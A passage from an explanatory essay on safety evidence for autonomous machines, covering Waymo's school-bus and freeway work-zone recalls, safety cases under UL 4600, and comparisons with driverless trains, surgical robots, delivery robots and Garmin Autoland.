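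Engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. A careful company looks for them before an accident happens. In Santa Monica, the Waymo hit the girl about 40 feet past the end of a school zone. If a safety case had relied on mapped school zones to slow the car down, that collision would have defeated it, even if the map was accurate. The company would then have to show that the car also slows down for queues of vehicles and children outside the zone.

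UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, describes what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover. Philip Koopman, whose criticisms of Waymo and Cruise appear above, led the work on it. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't leave out an awkward subject. The standard doesn't set a crash rate or require particular sensors.

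It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to parts of the argument. One indicator for the school case might be the number of times a car passes a loading bus, with a limit of zero. A single violation would show that something in the argument was wrong, even if no child was nearby and the fleet's injury rate was excellent. The company would have to find the mistake and correct both the case and the software.

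A software update should also reopen the case. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An engineer who traced which parts of the school argument depended on those predictions would have reached the fourth row of the table and could have rerun the bus tests. It is not publicly known whether Waymo did this and the tests missed the fault.

UL 4600 doesn't require a company to publish its safety case, and American law doesn't generally require it to have one. Waymo has published the method behind its safety case but not the full argument with its evidence. Regulators can demand parts of a safety case during an investigation, as NHTSA did in December 2025 with *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter to Waymo about school buses, but the public may see only the questions and not the answers. Companies have some good reasons to keep the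 full case secret, since it would help competitors and could help someone trick the cars. Those reasons hardly apply to the claims, the indicators and their limits. A school district could use these to check the company's argument against the district's own video.

UL 4600 also requires an assessor who is independent of the people who built the safety case. An assessor is most useful for finding doubts that the company's engineers have stopped noticing. An assessor who asked what the car does when "don't block the bus" conflicts with "wait for the bus" might have found the fault in Waymo's software before a child was near the car. But the company normally pays the assessor and chooses what to show them. An assessor also can't work out how often the cars pass stopped buses if nobody has counted how many they meet.

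### School buses: a fix that did not end the violations

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children and past the extended crossing arm. It continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side of the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

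The cars had recognised the buses. Waymo programs them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the August release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events, and the company installed a correction on its cars between 5 and 17 November.

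Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually travel to and from school. In an email from NHTSA to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to stop and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

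Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, though a citation can arrive well after the violation. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

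Waymo also said it believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. This may be true, because surveys of bus drivers suggest that American motorists illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year. However, that total isn't a rate per stopped bus.

The violations continued into 2026. By late January, the NTSB had opened its own inquiry (School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026)). Its cases include the Austin incident in which a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a bus was not active. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the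 total number of incidents confidential, and notes that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The fix could have made incidents much less frequent even if most of them came after it. The cars drove with the faulty release for about nine school weeks before the fix was complete, and about 36 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. If the incidents span that whole period, the weekly number could have fallen by almost 75 percent after the fix, and most incidents would still have come after it.

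If Waymo's reply is correct, it supports the idea that its cars have improved. Austin's school district issued 20 citations in about 15 weeks. At that rate, it would have issued about 27 more in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in those 20 weeks means the rate has fallen by at least 89 percent. This assumes that the district kept checking its video the same way and citing the violations it found.

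But the same reply makes the November 2025 fix look worse. If the violations stopped in March, those after the fix fell within about 15 school weeks. They could outnumber the incidents in the nine weeks before the fix only if the weekly number dropped by less than about 40 percent. So both statements could be true if the first fix did little and a later change did much more. People may also have reported more of the incidents once the investigation was in the news, or the later incidents may have had other causes, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer. NHTSA has the dates it needs to separate these explanations, and it could publish monthly counts without revealing how the software works.

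### Work zones: two recalls in one year

Waymo's cars had another fault on freeways that put road workers at risk. On 11 April 2026 one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger in one of the May incidents said police chased the car.

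Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It attributed the fault to software that sometimes failed to recognise the work zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the car also put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. The updated software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote assistants to help more if a car entered a work zone.

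Waymo began installing this software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car received it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars to return to Bay Area freeways in early August.

They soon entered closed lanes again. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 incursions from 1 October. Early in November, three cars entered an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Press accounts date the Burlingame incursions to either 5 or 9 November, which matters because Waymo changed its operating domain on 6 November to keep its cars away from freeway closures. Infobae dates three of the 11 incursions to 9 November, after the change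 that should have prevented them.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from deploying or testing driverless cars on any California freeway (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). The DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

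On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The first is for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep going, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The second concerns police and emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. At the end of November the DMV's restriction and NHTSA's school-bus query both still appeared to be in place.

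### Can a company show that a fault is gone?

Both cases suggest testing whether a company that says it has corrected a specific fault can show that the correction works. This test is much easier to apply than a comparison of death rates.

A company first has to explain what caused the fault. Waymo's school-bus report does this fairly well, because it names the software release that introduced the fault and explains how the car came to drive on. The work-zone report says only that the cars misjudged priorities "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, so it is more likely that a cause remains undiscovered.

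Next, engineers can replay the recorded incidents. The old software should fail in the replay as it did on the road. If it doesn't, the replay isn't a good copy. The new software should pass, including when engineers move the cones, change the light or put a truck in the way. Passing is necessary but doesn't prove much, since developers naturally write a correction that handles the incidents they have seen.

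After that, the company has to count what happens on the road, and for faults like these it doesn't need billions of miles. In a hypothetical case, the old software drove past one in 50 stopped school buses. If the new software then waits for 150 buses in a row, the company can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the new failure rate is lower. After 1,500 in a row, it can be equally confident that the rate is at least ten times lower. A fleet that meets 100 stopped buses each school day would reach 1,500 in three weeks.

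Freeway closures are harder because the cars tend to fail together. The 13 incursions in the June recall happened on only three days. All the cars run the same software, so if the first car mishandles a closure because of its layout, the next one probably will too. A hundred cars correctly passing the same row of cones is therefore much closer to one test than to a hundred, so a company should count the different closures its cars have handled. The advantage is that when one car enters a closure by mistake, the company can immediately send every other car another way.

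Finally, somebody other than the company should be able to check its count of violations. School districts have cameras on buses, and highway agencies know where they have closed lanes. A regulator could compare those records with the company's list of incidents. If the records contained violations that the company had missed, its count couldn't show whether the fault had been fixed.

The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV could make that condition testable by stating in advance how many different closures the cars must handle, with trained drivers at the wheel, and how many errors it would accept.

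### What should narrow the operating domain?

A regulator also has to decide when to act in the first place, and each possible trigger has its own drawbacks.

| Trigger | How soon it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | Late, since Waymo's cars average about one every ten weeks | Somebody has to be hurt first, and chance hides changes in the rate |
| Violation that endangers people | Early, if somebody records it | Human drivers commit many of the same violations |
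| Failed fix | After a second round of incidents | Incidents may have a new cause, so the company may dispute that the fix failed |
| Misleading report to a regulator | Whenever it comes to light | It is hard to tell from an honest mistake |

Regulators want to prevent injuries, but injuries are a poor trigger for action when the situation is rare. None of the 11 incursions since 1 October injured anyone. If each incursion had the same independent chance of a collision, 11 without one would still be compatible with a chance as high as 24 percent. Waiting for an injury would have meant exposing road workers to further incursions.

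Traffic violations give an earlier warning than crashes, but a regulator who acted on every one would restrict a safe fleet for stopping briefly in a bus lane. It makes more sense to act on violations that remove someone's protection, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out or entering a coned-off lane. Human drivers do these things too, but a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet, not just one.

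A failed fix casts doubt on the company's judgement as well as on the car. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the work-zone fault, and the company decided that its cars were ready to return to freeways. When the cars began entering work zones again, the DMV had good reason to want more than another assurance. The DMV should still check whether the new incidents have the same cause, or companies will learn to describe each correction so narrowly that it can't fail.

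The drawbacks of restricting driverless cars depend mostly on how much a regulator restricts. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that rides may take longer and cost more without freeways. The ban also moves some driving onto streets with more pedestrians. But at the rate Waymo has reported so far, its cars would have to drive 39 million extra miles on those streets to injure one more pedestrian, which is a small risk to accept for keeping the cars away from road crews.

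Suspending the whole fleet would do much more harm than a narrower limit. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. Waymo's benchmark implies that average human drivers covering that distance on the same streets would injure about 1.3 pedestrians a week, compared with 0.1 for Waymo's cars. A full suspension could therefore lead to about one extra pedestrian injury a week, so a regulator should order one only for a problem that a narrower limit can't address. Misleading reports from the company are one such problem, because officials rely on the company to tell them whether its cars are keeping to a narrower limit.

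The request from Austin's schools was closer to the freeway ban than to a suspension. It would have taken the cars off the road for an hour and a half each morning and afternoon on school days, about 9 percent of the week, though those are busy hours. Waymo could have offered a smaller restriction, such as keeping its cars off streets with bus stops at those times until the district's cameras had recorded a few weeks without a violation. It could then have returned to a few streets at a time, following the argument that a new fleet should grow in stages.

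## Would the same evidence do for other machines that work near people?

Other machines worked near people without a human at the controls before driverless cars did. London's Docklands Light Railway opened as a driverless system in 1987, and some surgeons already use robots that cut bone by themselves. Neither needed a record comparable to Waymo's 271.3 million miles first. These machines work in different places and fail in different ways, so a record that is convincing for a car may be the wrong evidence for a train or a surgical robot.

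### Trains and people on the track

Rail engineers sort trains into five grades of automation. In the highest grade, unattended operation, the train accelerates, brakes, works its doors and monitors the track for people with no staff on board. Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, expects such a system to be at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers (*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety*, 2024). The operator has to assess the risks while planning the system, before there is an operating record.

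Much of the protection is physical, such as the platform-edge barriers in the Glasgow Subway's upgrade. The regulator's rules also make warnings hard to dismiss. After obstacle detection stops a train, only an authorised person may let it continue, and that person must first record the suspected cause and how it was resolved. If something obstructs a door, neither the software nor a human may move the train until the obstruction has gone. A comparable rule would have made the Waymo in Austin wait until the school bus folded its stop arms, whatever the remote assistant answered.

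Main lines are harder to automate than metros because people can reach much of the track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) called driverless operation there "still an unsolved challenge", although fully automated metros were already in regular service. European law offers three routes to approval: following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The comparison can be with a human driver, if someone has measured how well drivers perform.

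*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) describes 711 measurements from 43 qualified train drivers, who sounded the horn in a simulator when they saw a cube on or near the track. The data show how quickly the drivers reacted but not how many cubes they missed, which a regulator would also need to know.

Tagiew and Balaji also cite accident data from one European region, which suggest that train drivers avoid only about 28 percent of collisions in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent) and 12 percent in all conditions. Stopping distance probably explains much of this. In German field tests, drivers typically saw a person 240 metres away by day and less than 60 metres away at night. Even if braking starts instantly, a train that slows at 1 metre per second squared needs 240 metres to stop from about 49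 mph and 60 metres to stop from just under 25 mph. A machine could therefore match a human driver and still fail to prevent most collisions.

Recent European trials started with parking trains, a low-speed task. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports tests in which the train consistently stopped at least 15 metres short of obstacles such as buffer stops. The system reduced speed when a person was in a zone beside the track and stopped when a person was on or very near the track. The tests with people were static, so they are weak evidence about a fast train on an open line.

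None of this gives an accident rate for driverless trains. Tagiew and Balaji note that railway operators seldom publish their incident records, so outsiders can't easily study trains the way IIHS studied Waymo.

### Robots that operate on patients

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. The surgeon controls every movement of 42 of them. Four can carry out programmed actions for a particular task. The other three generate a plan for the individual patient and carry it out, to mill bone, take prostate biopsies or harvest hair follicles.

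The surgeon watches the cutting tool while the bone-milling robot works. Lee and colleagues rate the robot's autonomy at level 3 of 5, while *Surgery 4.0* rates bone milling at level 4, so counts of "autonomous" robots depend on which scale the reviewer uses. In both accounts, the surgeon approves the plan and supervises. These are useful protections, but surgeons who watch a reliable robot may become less vigilant, as volunteers did in the automation experiments.

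The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots because the manufacturer had shown that the robot was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Only 19 had clinical test data, though these included the three most autonomous. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between each device and the last add up. Software updates to driverless cars raise a similar problem. The review counted clearances rather than injuries, so it doesn't measure how often these robots harm patients.

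Experimental robots go further. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and Kam, 2021) describes a robot that rejoined sections of bowel in living pigs, after an operator chose among plans the robot had generated. On tissue outside the body, it was more consistent and accurate than expert surgeons. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot trained by imitation carried out steps of a gallbladder removal successfully on all eight organs, again outside the body, with no human help.

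Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 percent, and an organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move as the patient breathes. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. The bone-milling robots are in use because they follow a plan that a surgeon has checked and cut tissue that keeps its shape.

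### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots come closer to pedestrians than cars do. Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia travel on pavements and crosswalks at up to 5 mph, carrying up to 55 pounds of cargo, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Their low speed is the main protection for people. If a loaded robot weighs 100 kilograms, its kinetic energy at 5 mph is one five-hundredth that of a two-tonne car at 25 mph. Several companies also have staff who monitor the robots remotely and help when one gets into trouble.

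Approval for delivery robots can be very easy to get. A 2020 Pennsylvania law treats them like pedestrians, and Philadelphia has no rules of its own. Chicago issues permits under a trial that ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it, and companies there must report injuries, according to CBS News. Los Angeles had not reassessed the results of its programme since adopting it, according to a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025).

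The two delivery-robot companies in Chicago, Coco and Serve, reported only a few safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. One man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot, though Serve said he walked away with no visible marks. In 2026, a robot from each company smashed a glass bus shelter within the same week.

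By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate was below one per 10,000 miles. Human drivers on Waymo's streets injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. An injury from a slow robot is probably much milder, so the two rates don't measure the same harm, but the robots' record is far too short to establish much.

Residents describe many more problems than the companies do. By 8 December 2025, more than 350 people had submitted incident reports through a petition to pause the robots, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). That is roughly one report for every 85 miles. People who visit such a petition are more likely than others to have a complaint, and many of the reports may concern a blocked path rather than a collision. But blocked paths matter too, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass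 By* (2026) notes that earlier studies of robots in public found distraction, obstruction and accessibility problems. Injury counts leave out cases where a wheelchair user has to go into the road to get around a stopped robot but isn't hurt.

### An aircraft that lands itself in an emergency

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over an aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button, and it can start itself, for example after an emergency descent for low cabin pressure, according to The Air Current. It then flies and lands the aircraft without help from anyone on board.

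Garmin Autoland won a major American aviation prize for 2020 as the first certified system of its kind, but its first confirmed use in a real emergency came only in December 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The authorities therefore certified it without any record from real emergencies, so the case for it must have rested on engineering analysis and staged tests. This is partly because, as Butler and Finelli argued, nobody can fly enough test hours to measure very rare failures.

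In Autoland's first emergency, a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system activated by itself. The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The plane landed safely and nobody was hurt. One success in one attempt could also come from a system that works only 5 percent of the time, so confidence in Autoland still has to come mainly from the evidence behind its certification.

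Autoland also doesn't have to be extremely reliable to be worth having. If nobody on board can fly, a system that lands safely nine times in ten would save most of the people who would otherwise die, though the same system would be unacceptable for routine landings.

### Five conditions for carrying evidence over

Whether a driverless car's kind of evidence would do for another machine depends on five conditions.

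| Machine | Is stopping safe? | How often does it meet people? | Is there a measured human baseline? | Have those at risk consented? | Can anyone control the surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Usually, less so on a freeway | Constantly | Yes, from police reports and mileage | Passengers yes, pedestrians no | Very little |
| Driverless metro train | Usually, but it takes a long distance | Rarely on the track, constantly at platforms | Partly, from studies of main-line drivers | Passengers yes, track workers only partly | Largely |
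| Surgical robot | Often, if a surgeon can take over | One patient per operation | For a few tasks | Normally yes | Largely, though patients vary |
| Delivery robot | Usually, but it may block the way | Constantly, at close range | No agreed one | No | Very little |
| Emergency Autoland | Not until it has landed | Mainly those on board | Not the usual one, since the pilot may be unconscious | Those on board partly, people below no | Partly |

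A machine that can safely stop can handle uncertainty by stopping and requesting help. A good record of doing so is useful evidence for trusting a delivery robot, but almost no evidence for trusting an aircraft, which has to keep flying when something goes wrong.

How often a machine encounters people determines what researchers should count. Metros average about one track intrusion per million passenger journeys, according to Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors*, and about 65 percent of intrusions are intentional. To show that its trains mishandle fewer than one in 100 intrusions, an operator would need about 300 in a row without a failure. A metro with a million journeys a day would take most of a year to record 300 intrusions, however many miles its trains ran, and some of those people would enter too close to a train for any system to stop the train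 in time.

For delivery robots, the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argues that each robot trip replaces a car trip, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. If he is right, and the replaced drivers are like those in Waymo's benchmark, the robots need about 8.7 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show that they are at least as safe. Coco claims a total of just over one million miles of deliveries. But if a courier would otherwise have brought the food on foot, the robot has to be compared with someone who hardly ever injures anybody.

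Consent affects how much uncertainty in the evidence is acceptable. A patient who knows that a robot is new can weigh that against the expected benefit and refuse, but pedestrians can't. A Chicago alderman said the delivery robots "emerged overnight", according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. Officials should therefore ask for stronger evidence before they expose pedestrians to a comparable risk.

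### Why some machines needed less operating data

Control of the surroundings best explains why metros went driverless before main lines. Both run trains on rails, but driverless operation became routine on metros while it remained unsolved on main lines. If barriers keep people off the track, the operator can inspect the barriers before the first train runs and doesn't have to prove that the train detects every child. A city can't fence pedestrians off from most of its streets, so a robotaxi company has to show that the car itself responds properly to them.

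Surgical robots and Autoland needed less operating data for other reasons. A surgeon supervises the robot and can take over, while Autoland is meant for use when nobody else on board may be able to land the plane. But the FDA also requires less clinical evidence under its equivalence route than under its route for high-risk devices, so early clearance doesn't by itself show that a robot was more trustworthy.

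Delivery robots meet few of the five conditions and were still put on pavements with little data. Officials may reasonably accept this because a slow, light machine is unlikely to kill anyone it hits. That reasoning would not justify faster or heavier robots, and it doesn't address the problem of robots blocking pavements.

### Where a low injury rate would mislead

A low injury rate can also reflect protection that the machine won't have elsewhere. If a metro with platform doors has no deaths on the track, the doors may be the reason. On an open line, the same trains would depend on their obstacle detection, which had hardly been tested on the metro.

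Flying hours are almost irrelevant to judging Autoland. About 1,700 aircraft carry it, according to a Garmin figure in Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*. They could fly for years without Autoland hurting anyone because nobody had needed it. The useful count is the number of activations, including any when the pilot was fit to fly.

A surgical robot's injury rate depends on both the robot and the surgeon supervising it. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous cut in one operation out of 100, and the surgeon stops it in time in 49 cases out of 50. Patients would be hurt in one operation out of 5,000, but if a hospital relied on this record to leave the robot unsupervised, it would see 50 times as many injuries. Hospitals could avoid this mistake by recording every time a surgeon stops the robot and working out what would otherwise have happened, as Waymo's researchers did when their test operators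 took control of the car.
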